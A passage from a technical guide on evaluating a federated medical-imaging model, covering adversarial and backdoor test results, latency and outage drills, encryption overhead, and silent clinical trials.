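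These results don't show a hospital which training method is safest, because the answer changes with one design choice. However, a frozen public encoder is a weakness, because an outsider can download most of the model without access to any hospital's systems. Bortsova and colleagues found a related effect in models that start from public weights and then continue training. On eye and chest images, attacks transferred much better between two such models than between models trained from scratch, although the opposite was true for tissue samples in their main test.

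### What the two defences achieved

Fime and colleagues also tested two defences that work when the model reads an image and need no retraining. Test-time counterattack (TTC) adds a little random noise to the image and measures how far the encoder's output moves. Adversarial images tend to be unusually stable under such noise, so if the output barely moves, TTC changes the image to push the output away from its original position. CLIPure adjusts the encoder's output to make it more like that of a clean image, without changing the image itself.

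Fime and colleagues conclude that both defences reduce the harm and that CLIPure does so more consistently. Their accuracy figures for FedAvg under PGD are less reassuring.

| Images | Attack | No defence | TTC | CLIPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs | Weak | 77.0% | 21.0% | 73.8% |
| | Medium | 64.4% | 20.0% | 63.3% |
| | Strong | 49.1% | 16.2% | 53.2% |
| Bowel tissue | Weak | 37.8% | 31.3% | 39.0% |
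| | Medium | 20.3% | 26.4% | 24.6% |
| | Strong | 12.4% | 22.7% | 19.2% |
| Kidney cells | Weak | 3.7% | 32.1% | 3.7% |
| | Medium | 0.4% | 32.1% | 0.4% |
| | Strong | 0.0% | 32.1% | 0.0% |

On organs, TTC reduced accuracy far more than the weak attack did. CLIPure raised accuracy by at most seven points in any row and did not raise it on kidney cells. TTC's gain on kidney cells was large, but its accuracy was exactly 32.07% under all four attacks at all three strengths. A model that gives every image the same label would produce such a constant score, so TTC may have made the model useless rather than safer.

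CLIPure's results with FedPer are also odd because accuracy on bowel tissue under PGD rose from 24.6% to 48.5% as the attack was allowed larger changes to the images. An attacker allowed larger changes can still make every smaller one, so a well-run attack can't become less effective as the limit rises. When accuracy rises instead, it usually means that the attack is not working properly against the defence.

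The paper reports that TTC makes each prediction take about 1.2 times as long, and CLIPure about 1.8 times. It does not give the defended models' accuracy on clean images, which a hospital would need to know before installing either defence.

### The backdoor result

In a separate test, Fime and colleagues planted a backdoor during training. Under FedAvg, the attack success rate reached 99.93% on bowel tissue and 100% on kidney cells. The attack was poorly hidden, however, because accuracy on clean images fell from 84.74% to 18.69% for bowel tissue and from 58.96% to 32.07% for kidney cells.

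A model that gives every image the attacker's chosen label would also have a 100% success rate, but would be right only about images that really have that label. The 32.07% on kidney cells is the same figure that TTC produced, which supports this explanation. Any hospital that ran an ordinary accuracy test would notice such a model.

Less dramatic results in the same experiment are more worrying because an accuracy test would miss the backdoors. With FedProx, the backdoor worked on 51% to 56% of bowel images, while clean accuracy stayed at about 76%. With FedBN, it worked on at least 97% of kidney images without noticeably reducing clean accuracy. Fime and colleagues do not report the baseline used in phase 2, which is the trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model.

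### Running the test

Clinicians should help choose the budget, because the visibility of alterations depends on the kind of image. Bortsova and colleagues found that alterations with a budget of 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1, were subtly visible on chest X-rays but almost invisible on eye photographs and images of tissue samples. They judged this themselves, without asking clinicians. For the pneumothorax model, the team could show radiologists a mix of original and altered X-rays at several budgets, on the monitors they normally use. The radiologists would record whether each image shows a pneumothorax and whether it looks altered.

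The radiologists' answers give two limits. The smaller is the largest change they don't notice, and the larger is the largest change that doesn't affect their diagnosis. Both are worth testing because, in the example, the model sorts the reading list before a radiologist opens the X-ray, so even a visible change could delay a patient.

The team should save each altered X-ray in the hospital's file format and send it through the normal preprocessing, because rounding to whole grey levels or resizing the image may remove part of the change. The team should also increase the number of attack steps until adding more no longer helps. In *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023), doubling the steps from 20 to 40 raised the attack success rate on tissue images from 61% to 82%.

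Random noise of the same size as an attack serves as a control. Bortsova and colleagues shuffled each attack's pixel changes, which keeps their sizes but destroys the pattern. On chest X-rays with a budget of 0.02, FGSM reduced the AUC from 0.75 to 0.55, while the shuffled version left it at 0.75, so the pattern caused the damage. On eye photographs with a budget of 0.06, however, the shuffled changes reduced the AUC from 0.86 to 0.73, which means part of the attack's effect at that size was ordinary image corruption.

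The team then checks whether images altered to fool one hospital's model also fool the others. If all ten hospitals use identical copies and identical preprocessing, an image that fools one model will fool them all. The test becomes informative when hospitals adjust the model locally or add noise to it for privacy. In Darzi and colleagues' experiment, which used three sites and added such noise, the average error transfer rate was between 75% and 91%, depending on the images and the attack. The pneumothorax team can again use public X-rays for this test.

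The example plan also includes an outsider who can alter individual X-rays and see whether the model flags them. The team can simulate this attacker with a substitute model trained on public X-rays, but should also let the attacker try several versions of each image and keep the one that works. The team should limit the attacker to a realistic number of tries, since hospital staff would probably notice a thousand versions of one X-ray.

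A defence also needs testing against an attacker who knows how it works. For example, if the defence blurs each X-ray before it reaches the model, the tester should calculate the gradient through both the blur and the model. Bortsova and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers who knew about a defence easily defeated it. Fime and colleagues used the same attacks with and without the defences, so their results are weak evidence of how the defences would perform against an informed attacker.

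Adversarial training, which trains a model on altered images with their correct labels, is a common defence, but attacks by insiders can still succeed against it. *Fed-Safe* (Darzi, Sijtsema and van Ooijen, 2023) tested it with three sites. In the hardest setting on tissue images, attacks still succeeded 54% of the time at the attacker's own site and 32% on average. The paper also cites evidence that adversarial training makes it easier to extract private data from a model, which is a problem for a federation meant to protect patients' records.

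Any defence may also make the model worse on clean X-rays. The ten hospitals see about 4,000 patients with pneumothorax a year. If a defence lowers sensitivity on clean X-rays from 92% to 89%, the model misses 120 more of these patients a year. Suppose the same defence prevents a missed diagnosis in 60% of the pneumothorax patients whose X-rays attackers have altered. It would then prevent more misses than it causes only if attackers altered the X-rays of more than 200 such patients a year.

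For this reason, the example plan relies partly on checking files. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, suggest storing a hash of each image at capture and comparing it with the hash of the file that reaches the model. This would expose even an insider's perfectly designed change, unless the insider can also replace the stored hash. To test the check, the team changes one pixel after the X-ray leaves the scanner and confirms that the software rejects the file. The check can't catch tampering before capture, such as a printed pattern stuck to the lens of an eye camera.

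### Would anyone do this?

Finlayson and colleagues argue that the threat is serious mainly because of financial incentives. In the United States, insurers use software to decide which claims to pay, and some healthcare providers already shape their records to suit it. One professional society advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome rather than the syndrome itself, because insurers were likely to reject claims that combined it with obesity. If an insurer paid for skin cancer surgery only after a model confirmed the diagnosis, a dishonest clinic could alter the photograph to get that confirmation.

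A company could also add noise to the scans taken after treatment so that its drug appears to work. A doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid could add phrases to the record that get the prescription past an insurer's algorithm. *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning* describes how researchers could alter data to make their own model look better. This is another reason for someone outside the development team to hold the test images.

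Finlayson and colleagues do not discuss sabotage as a motive. It is possible, but someone who can alter X-rays inside a hospital network could probably do more harm by deleting them or locking the whole system for ransom. Subtle changes make sense mainly for an attacker who needs to stay unnoticed, such as a fraudster.

Sceptics can point out that simpler methods often work, such as submitting another patient's image or exaggerating a bill, and these require no gradient calculations. Finlayson and colleagues accept this, and expect sophisticated attacks only once insurers start to catch the simple ones. Sceptics can also cite research on self-driving cars, where changing angles and light can spoil a carefully designed pattern. This argument is weaker in medicine because hospitals take images from standard positions with standard exposure, according to the 2018 paper.

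Ordinary image faults deserve more of a hospital's time than adversarial inputs. Blur, poor exposure and wrong preprocessing can occur without an attacker, as FLIP's sideways radiographs showed. Adversarial tests are also a poor substitute for tests of these faults, since the 2019 paper stresses that adversarial noise has almost no chance of arising by accident. A model could resist PGD but fail on a blurred X-ray, so the team still needs the scanner variations from phase 4.

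There is little evidence of real attacks. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. In 2025, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* still described misuse by drug companies or healthcare providers as a possibility. Neither statement rules out undetected attacks, and a successful attacker would want to avoid detection. Medical images are also easier to access than they should be. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million of them on unprotected servers, where strangers could view them, though it did not show that anyone had altered them.

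The effort spent on adversarial testing should therefore depend more on how the model is used than on its accuracy under PGD. The pneumothorax model only sorts a reading list, and nobody gets paid for a flag, so the file check and a basic attack test are enough. The remaining time is better spent on ordinary faults. If an insurer later made payment depend on the model's answer, hospitals and clinics would have a reason to manipulate it, and the team would need to write a new threat model.

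## Testing latency, overload and lost connections

A model can find every pneumothorax and still fail patients if its results arrive late or reach nobody. From July 2022 to July 2024, a Philips heart-monitoring service did not send some abnormal heart rhythms to technicians for review. An algorithm had identified these rhythms, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the fault. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault.

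In phase 6 of the example plan, the team measures how long the pneumothorax model's results take to reach a radiologist, first under normal and heavy traffic and then when computers or connections fail. Delays during training need separate tests, because no patient is waiting for a training round to finish.

### From the clinical decision to a time budget

A model's time budget depends on the decision its result should change. The pneumothorax model changes the order in which radiologists open X-rays, so a flag is useless if it arrives after a radiologist has opened the X-ray.

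Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, timed a similar system in a network of 12 hospitals. The system checked 97,651 X-rays for urgent, unexpected pneumothoraces without showing its flags to clinicians. Half of the flags were ready within 24 seconds of the examination. Radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to notify the treating team, and a quarter of notifications came within 14.6 minutes.

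If waits are similar at the ten hospitals in the example, a flag that arrives after five minutes would still be early enough to help most patients. The team could therefore accept five minutes for a backlog after an outage, and keep the plan's limit of one minute for 99% of X-rays during heavy traffic.

Until the model has scored an X-ray, flagged X-rays overtake it, just as they overtake a pneumothorax that the model missed. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, give a formula for the average wait of patients with the disease:

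W = Se × W₊ + (1 − Se) × W₋

Here Se is the software's sensitivity, W₊ the average wait for flagged images and W₋ the average wait for the rest. In one of their examples, a single radiologist needs ten minutes per image and is busy 80% of the time. One image in ten shows the disease, and the software has a sensitivity of 95% and wrongly flags 11% of disease-free images. Their simplest model gives an average wait of 40 minutes without the software. With it, flagged images wait about 2 minutes and unflagged ones about 49, so a patient whose flag never arrives waits longer than if the hospital had no software.

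The average wait for patients with the disease falls by about 36 minutes, to about 4 minutes. Thompson and colleagues put the saving at about an hour, but that can't be right if patients originally wait only 40 minutes.

The acceptable delay differs for other conditions. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, survival can fall by 7.6% for each hour treatment is delayed after blood pressure drops, according to earlier research cited in *Machine Learning Model to Identify Sepsis Patients in the Emergency Department*. Yet the sepsis system in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* collects patient data only once an hour. A new blood-pressure reading therefore takes half an hour on average to reach the model, and a faster processor would not shorten that delay. A widely used sepsis score from Epic, a maker of health-record software, is recalculated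 every 15 minutes, which reduces the average delay to 7.5 minutes.

An alert can also come too late because the model detects the disease late. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which covered two emergency departments, the median lead time before sepsis onset was 0 minutes, so about half of the alerts gave no warning. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested a newer version at four institutions. Its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours, which is a good reason to report times separately for each hospital.

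### Timing the whole path

The model's own calculation may be a small part of the delay. In Huang and colleagues' system it took a median of 3 seconds, compared with 24 seconds until the flag was ready. The team should record the time at five points:

1. The scanner finishes the X-ray.
2. The file reaches the model's server.
3. The model starts its calculation.
4. The model finishes.
5. The result appears in the radiologist's reading list.

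All the computers need synchronised clocks. If the scanner's clock is 30 seconds slow, every X-ray will seem to take 30 seconds longer than it did.

The team should take these measurements on the hospital's live connections. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) uses the term "infrastructure shift" for the difference between extracting data live and taking it from a research database. For example, live data may arrive in the wrong order. Huang and colleagues' system prompted calls to the treating team about six X-rays that, on later review, did not meet the system's own criteria. The patients' locations and earlier imaging reports had reached the health record too late. Waiting for such information reduces mistakes but slows the system, so the team should also log what was missing when the model ran.

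For each hospital, the report should give the median, the 95th percentile and the 99th percentile, which is the delay that only the slowest 1% of X-rays exceed. These figures for two hospitals are invented:

| | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 20 seconds | 35 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Hospital B | 18 seconds | 90 seconds | 12 minutes |

Hospital B has the shorter median wait, but about 200 of the 20,000 X-rays it takes each year wait more than 12 minutes for a score. This 1% may not be random. If the slowest files come from patients who needed several views, or from nights when the server makes its backups, the same kinds of patients wait every time.

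A median can also hide an improvement. *The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool* compared patients before and after a hospital introduced a new screening score. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 45 minutes, but the share of patients treated within an hour rose from 61.4% to 79.5%. One of the paper's figures is wrong, because it gives an upper quartile of 56 minutes before the change, which would mean that at least 75% of patients got antibiotics within an hour, not 61.4%.

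Measuring the slowest 1% of X-rays requires a large sample, since 100 X-rays include only one in that group and 1,000 include ten. A hospital in the example takes about 18 days to collect 1,000 X-rays.

The team must also count results that never arrive. Suppose the model scores 980 of 1,000 X-rays within 50 seconds but never returns scores for the other 20. A log of completed results would show a 99th-percentile latency of at most 50 seconds, even though 2% of the X-rays never got a score. The team should compare the results with the scanner's list of examinations to find any that are missing.

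Published timings rarely meet this standard. Huang and colleagues report that a quarter of flags took longer than 44.8 seconds, but not how long the slowest took. *Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow* (Temmen, Becks and colleagues, 2023) gives averages and ranges. The software took 60 seconds on average to check a brain scan for a blocked large vessel, compared with 395 seconds for radiologists. But it found only 12 of 23 blockages (52%), while five radiologists found 87% on average. The abstract reports a detection rate of 77% for the software, but that figure excludes the type of blockage it most often missed.

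Saving time at one step may not speed up treatment. In *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow*, the average time to a radiology report fell from 30.6 to 22 minutes after a hospital introduced stroke software, but the time from arrival to treatment did not change. In *CATalyze-AI*, the time from scan to transfer request fell by about 7 minutes, with no clear change in the time from arrival to request. But in a randomised trial, *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, doctors began removing clots 11 minutes sooner with the software. The pneumothorax team should therefore base its pass mark on the time until the flag appears, and measure the effect on treatment in the pilot.

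### Thirty X-rays after an outage

Suppose one hospital runs the model on a single processor that takes 40 seconds per X-ray. The network fails, and when it comes back, 30 X-rays reach the model at once. The seventh score is ready after 4 minutes 40 seconds and the eighth after 5 minutes 20 seconds, so only seven X-rays meet the five-minute target. The last score is ready after 20 minutes.

Patients who arrive after the outage also wait. If the model scores X-rays in order of arrival, an X-ray taken a minute after the network returns is not scored for almost 20 minutes.

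| Change | Scores within five minutes | Last score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 30 | 20 minutes |
| Two processors | 14 of 30 | 10 minutes |
| Four processors | 28 of 30 | 5 minutes 20 seconds |
| Five processors | 30 of 30 | 4 minutes |
| Emergency X-rays first | 7 of 30, including all six from the emergency department | 20 minutes |
| Skipping 12 X-rays that radiologists have already read | 7 of 18 | 12 minutes |

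Adding processors is the only change in the table that raises the number of scores produced within five minutes, but most of the five processors would be idle on a normal day. Renting processors from a cloud service avoids paying for idle ones, but doesn't help if the hospital's internet connection is still down.

A priority queue changes which patients get the seven early scores. The software can't sort X-rays by pneumothorax before scoring them, but it can sort them by whether they came from the emergency department and whether a radiologist has already read them. However, a routine X-ray with an unexpected pneumothorax moves further back in the queue.

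An X-ray without a flag could be one that the model considered normal, one still in the queue or one that the software lost. Mistaking a missing result for a normal one is dangerous, so the reading list should show "flagged", "not flagged" or "no result". In the example, 23 X-rays would show "no result" after five minutes and keep their normal place in the list. The model should keep working on them, because a late flag still helps if nobody has opened the X-ray.

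Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe a precedent in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, a sepsis model that labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of guessing. Such a message also discourages staff from treating a missing flag as a normal finding. The FDA warned about a similar misuse of stroke software in *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, where it reminded doctors that these products only prioritize cases and that nobody should rely on them for a diagnosis.

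The message and the priority queue cost little, so the hospital should have both. It also needs a second processor, because one fails the plan's gate even without an outage. Suppose the busiest hour brings ten X-rays, so the test sends 20 an hour at random times. The processor is busy only 22% of the time. But an X-ray that takes 40 seconds to score can wait at most 20 seconds if it is to finish within a minute, and the standard formula for such a queue gives the share that manage this:

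(1 − 0.222) × e^(20 × 20/3600) ≈ 0.87

About 13% of X-rays take longer than a minute, but the plan allows only 1%. With a second processor, just over 99% would finish in time.

The test program has to send X-rays on a fixed schedule, whether or not earlier results have come back. If it waits for each result before sending the next X-ray, a queue never forms and every X-ray appears to take 40 seconds.

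### Slow and missing hospitals during training

In synchronous training, each round takes as long as the slowest hospital. If nine hospitals take 20 minutes and the tenth takes three hours, 50 rounds take more than six days instead of 17 hours. The delay is inconvenient, but hospitals can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

A deadline speeds up training but changes whose patients the model learns from. If the tenth hospital misses the deadline in 40 of 50 rounds, its average weight falls from 10% to 2%. It may be slow because it is small and has old computers, in which case the model learns less from the kind of patients small hospitals treat. If it also holds six of the federation's ten training images of an unusual pneumothorax, the model trains on only the other four in most rounds.

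To measure this effect, the team can repeat the clean simulation ten times, leaving out a different hospital each time. Using the same five seeds for each hospital takes 50 training runs. The team should test each model at all ten hospitals, including the one it left out, because that hospital will still use the model. It should also simulate a hospital that drops out only for the last ten rounds.

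Missing hospitals also weaken the defences. If two of ten hospitals drop out, Krum no longer has enough sites to withstand three bad ones. A trimmed mean that drops three values from each end has nothing left to average when only six take part. If only five of the ten take part, a hostile hospital's share of the round doubles, so an attacker could gain influence by knocking others offline. The plan should set a minimum number of hospitals per round, and the coordinator should postpone any round that falls short.

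The coordinator could instead accept late updates, but a late update is calculated to correct an earlier version of the model. Suppose one parameter should rise from 0 to 1, and each round halves the remaining distance. After four rounds it has reached 0.94. A hospital that started from the first model now sends its update of +0.5, which is eight times the remaining distance.

One update this late does little harm when the other nine hospitals are up to date, because the average moves the parameter to 1.02. If three of the ten updates are this late, the parameter moves to 1.11, which is further from the right value than it was before the round. A robust combining rule might block the late updates, but it could also wrongly flag the hospitals that sent them as attackers.

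Every update should therefore carry the version number of the model it started from, so that the coordinator can shrink or reject updates based on old versions. The team can test this rule by delaying one hospital's updates by one, three and five rounds, then delaying updates from three hospitals in the same way.

### What encryption adds to training

Homomorphic encryption lets a coordinator add up updates without decrypting them, but it takes extra computing, and how much depends heavily on how the hospitals' data are divided. Yüksel (2026) studied this in *A unified framework for secure and intelligent ECG signal processing*, a doctoral dissertation at Istanbul Technical University. He divided a public collection of 21,799 heart recordings (ECGs) among simulated hospitals in four ways. The overheads and accuracies below come from his summary, *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for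 Real-Time ECG Monitoring*. The third column applies each overhead to a hypothetical 20-minute round.

| How the data were divided | Added computing | A 20-minute round becomes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different patients, same measurements | 30% | 26 minutes | 97.8% |
| Different patients, plus one site with ECG measurements for all of them | 58% | 32 minutes | 98.2% |
| Same patients, different measurements | 456% | 1 hour 51 minutes | 99.9% |
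| A mixed arrangement in which one site also holds the diagnoses and combines the updates | 1,200% | 4 hours 20 minutes | 97.1% |

The ten hospitals in the example hold the same kind of X-ray from different patients, so the 30% figure applies to them. The third arrangement would apply if, for example, a hospital held patients' X-rays and a separate laboratory held their blood tests. Training could not simply continue without the laboratory, because every patient's record would be incomplete.

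The abstract of *Federated learning with homomorphic encryption for secure real time ECG anomaly detection* (2026) gives overheads from 30% to 456% but leaves out the 1,200% case, so someone who reads only the abstract could underestimate the range. Help Net Security notes in *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* that real hospitals have messier data and networks than simulated ones, which tends to raise the overhead.

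The accuracies also don't isolate the effect of encryption. A model trained on pooled data reached 98.5%, less than the 99.9% in the third row. Encryption can't explain that gain, so something else must differ between the two experiments.

*Accelerating Vertical Federated Learning* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports a system for sites that hold different data on the same patients. It cuts the computing overhead of encryption by up to 41%. A 41% cut would reduce Yüksel's 456% to about 270%. *A Selective Homomorphic Encryption Approach for Faster Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Korkmaz and Rao, 2025) describes encrypting only part of each update, which saves time but requires someone to judge which parts are safe to expose.

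These percentages apply to training, when the hospitals encrypt their updates. The finished model can score an X-ray without that step, so they don't describe a delay at the bedside. Yüksel timed patient monitoring separately, with ordinary encryption, and found that encrypting and sending each ECG segment took less than 50 milliseconds. The 1,200% figure therefore gives a hospital no reason to expect slow alerts if it adopts encrypted training.

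### Outage drills

The team should run these drills on a copy of the clinical system with invented patients.

| Drill | What the team does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the network | Disconnects the model's server, then reconnects it | The reading list shows "no result" within five minutes, and every X-ray reaches the model after reconnection |
| Fill the queue | Sends 30 X-rays at once, then continues normal traffic | Emergency X-rays go first, and no X-ray disappears |
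| Send oversized files | Sends an examination with far more images than usual, and a CT scan by mistake | The software processes or rejects the file without holding up other patients |
| Restart during a case | Switches off the server after the model has calculated a score but before it has saved it | The model scores the X-ray again, and one result appears under the right patient |

Ordinary scanner settings, as well as faults, can produce oversized files. Temmen and colleagues used scans with slices 0.5 millimetres thick, and expect that 1-millimetre slices and a more efficient file format would shorten transfer and processing. A scanner technician who changes such a setting could slow down the model without knowing it.

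Past outages can help the team decide how long the network drill should last. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, including disruptions to imaging systems. About 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, but 8% took more than 48 hours. The researchers measured this over the internet, so they could have missed failures in internal systems.

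A hospital in the example takes about 110 X-rays in 48 hours, and one processor would need 73 minutes to score them. Cyberattacks can last much longer, and *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* cites an average of more than 24 days when an attack forces a hospital to use its downtime procedures. After 24 days, the backlog would be about 1,300 X-rays, or more than 14 hours of computing, and radiologists would already have read nearly all of them. The drill should check that the software recognises which X-rays have been read and starts with the patients who are still waiting.

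Short interruptions need a drill too. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that a sepsis system at Duke University Hospital was available 99.34% of the time during a six-month pilot, which leaves about 29 hours offline. That could be one long outage or about 350 five-minute outages. Staff would notice a long outage, but they might miss short ones unless the software reports every X-ray it failed to score.

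## Silent trials, local pilots and withdrawal

The outage drills use invented patients, and most of the earlier tests use stored or public X-rays. In the silent trial, phase 7 of the example plan, the pneumothorax model runs on current patients' X-rays for the first time, but the staff treating them don't see its output. In phase 8, one hospital starts to use the flags, and if that goes well, the other hospitals follow a few at a time. The conditions in this table are illustrative.

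| | Silent trial | Local pilot | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | All ten hospitals, for three months | One hospital, for three months | Two or three more hospitals at a time |
| Entry conditions | The model has passed phases 1 to 6, and its version and threshold are fixed | The hospital has passed its own silent trial, and staff have practised switching off the flags | The pilot has passed, and so has the new hospital's silent trial |
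| Measures | Sensitivity, false alarms, delays and missing results | Reading times with and without flags, ignored flags, harm to patients | The same measures every month, and the number of flags every week |
| Who watches | A radiologist outside the development team | A radiologist at the hospital who can switch off the flags without asking anyone | A radiologist at each hospital, and a safety group that sees all the results |
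| What stops it | A result under the wrong patient, or a score below the pass mark | Serious harm traced to the model, or too many misses in a row | The pilot's rules at one hospital, or the same fault at two |

### The case for testing at every hospital

The international project CANAIRI is developing guidance for silent trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduce the project in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* and argue that hospitals lack local evidence of how well, fairly and safely AI tools work. They also recommend silent trials for choosing thresholds, checking data security and seeing whether a tool fits into the staff's work.

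Models often perform worse at a new site. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* cites a review in which 81% of external validations of radiology algorithms showed a decline in performance, and about a quarter showed a drop in AUC of at least 0.10. Performance can also decline over time. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, a system that reads clinical notes did worse in a three-month silent trial than on older notes.

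The ten hospitals in the example still need a silent trial, even though they helped to train the model and phase 3 tested it on their stored X-rays. Stored X-rays usually reach the model through an export program and live ones through the hospital's network, so a fault on the live route would not show up until the silent trial.

### A silent trial that exposed a failure

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe such a fault at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto in *The silent trial*. Their model reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, and predicts which kidneys are obstructed and will need surgery. From August to December 2020, a research team ran it on 523 new kidney scans while the doctors worked as usual.

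| Test of the image-only model | AUC | Obstructed kidneys found | Other kidneys correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after the repair | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first trial, the model flagged every kidney. A team that measured only sensitivity would have given it a perfect score.

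The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, because the new ones were younger and the proportion of left and right kidneys had changed. Adding age and kidney side to the model's inputs raised the AUC only to 0.51. They then noticed that the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG before running the model restored most of the lost performance.

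Kwong and colleagues identify the file format as the main cause but do not explain why it affected the model so badly. An AUC of exactly 0.50 suggests that the model gave every image nearly the same score. Slight compression artefacts seem unlikely to do that, but a different scale of pixel values could. Planting wrong pixel scales in phase 2 would not have caught this fault, because the training data was fine and only the live images differed.

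Judged by AUC alone, the repair also looks more complete than it was. In the second silent trial, on 711 scans, the AUC was slightly higher than on the stored images, but the model still flagged almost half of the unobstructed kidneys, partly because the threshold now caught more of the obstructed ones. The hospital would have to decide whether that many false alarms are acceptable.

### How long a silent trial should last

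At a prevalence of 2%, a hospital needs about 50 / 0.02 = 2,500 X-rays to collect 50 with a pneumothorax. A hospital that takes 20,000 X-rays a year reaches that number in about six and a half weeks.

Suppose the model finds 45 of the 50, or 90%. The Wilson interval shows which true sensitivities are compatible with that result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, the interval runs from 79% to 96%.

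| Trial | Pneumothoraces found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital, six and a half weeks | 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| One hospital, three months | 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| Ten hospitals, three months | 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

The plan requires a sensitivity of at least 80% at each hospital. After six and a half weeks, a hospital with a measured sensitivity of 90% still can't quite rule out a true sensitivity below 80%, which is a good reason to run the trial for three months. The team should set a minimum number of cases as well as an end date, since a hospital that expects 50 cases will get fewer than 43 about one time in seven.

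The system that reads clinical notes made 31,824 judgements in its silent trial, but they came from only 884 notes. The number of notes matters more than the number of judgements, just as the number of patients matters more than the number of X-rays when patients are X-rayed repeatedly.

Small groups of patients are a related problem. Kwong and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% for girls in the second silent trial, with an interval of 100% to 100%, but only six scans of girls in that trial showed an obstructed kidney. A model with a true sensitivity of 61% would find all six about 5% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the model is safe for girls.

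The team should check the results every month, as researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did in the six-month silent trial described in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. Suppose the pneumothorax model finds 31 of 33 cases in the first month, 31 of 33 in the second and 23 of 34 in the third. Its total of 85 out of 100 passes the hospital's mark, although something clearly went wrong in the third month.

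### Who checks the hidden answers

Many silent trials measure the model against weak evidence of what was wrong with the patient. The preprint of *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (published in *Nature Health* in February 2026) found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, 75 of which described a silent evaluation. Nearly all of the 75 reported technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against the clinical facts at the hospital, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. Researchers also paid less attention to how staff would work with the tool.

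No formal guidelines for silent trials exist, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, says there that she would like the trials to become mandatory. The case for them is strong, but some of the evidence comes from people who advocate them, since four of the Toronto study's researchers, including McCradden, also wrote the paper introducing CANAIRI.

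A worked example shows why the checking matters. In three months, a hospital takes 5,000 X-rays, and its radiologists report 100 pneumothoraces. The model flags 90 of these and 245 other X-rays, so its sensitivity seems to be 90%. A second radiologist then rereads the 245 and finds five pneumothoraces that the first reading missed. The model has therefore flagged 95 of 105 pneumothoraces, and its sensitivity is still about 90%.

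However, nobody has looked for pneumothoraces that both the radiologist and the model missed. They would be among the 4,655 X-rays that neither marked. If the second radiologist rereads a random 500 of these and finds one case, the full set probably contains about nine. Sensitivity is then roughly 95 out of 114, or 83%. An estimate based on one case is rough, but leaving these X-rays out would mean assuming that they contain no missed cases.

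Some of the overlooked patients may still be in danger, so a radiologist who isn't treating them should review the disagreements the same day and call the ward if a patient needs help. The team records the original reading first so that the call does not affect the comparison.

The silent trial also needs ethical review before it starts. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that such studies usually qualify for faster review in the United States, although the ethics board must still decide whether the software counts as a medical device. The guide requires teams to document stress tests with difficult images before the model influences care.

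### Comparing the shared model with a local one

Each hospital should also train a model on its own X-rays and run it silently beside the global one. Without this comparison, a hospital can't tell whether its patients benefit from the federation.

Kazlouski, Montoya Perez and colleagues made this comparison for prostate cancer in *Towards practical federated learning and evaluation for medical prediction models* (2025). They used 11 public datasets from hospitals in several countries to predict which men had a cancer serious enough to justify a biopsy. For each hospital, they compared a model trained only on that hospital's data, a federated model, and a federated model trained without that hospital's data. They call the last option "free-riding", because the hospital gets a model without contributing to it.

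| Training | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| All data pooled | 0.847 |
| Federated, including the hospital | 0.842 |
| At the hospital alone | 0.840 |
| Federated, without the hospital | 0.839 |

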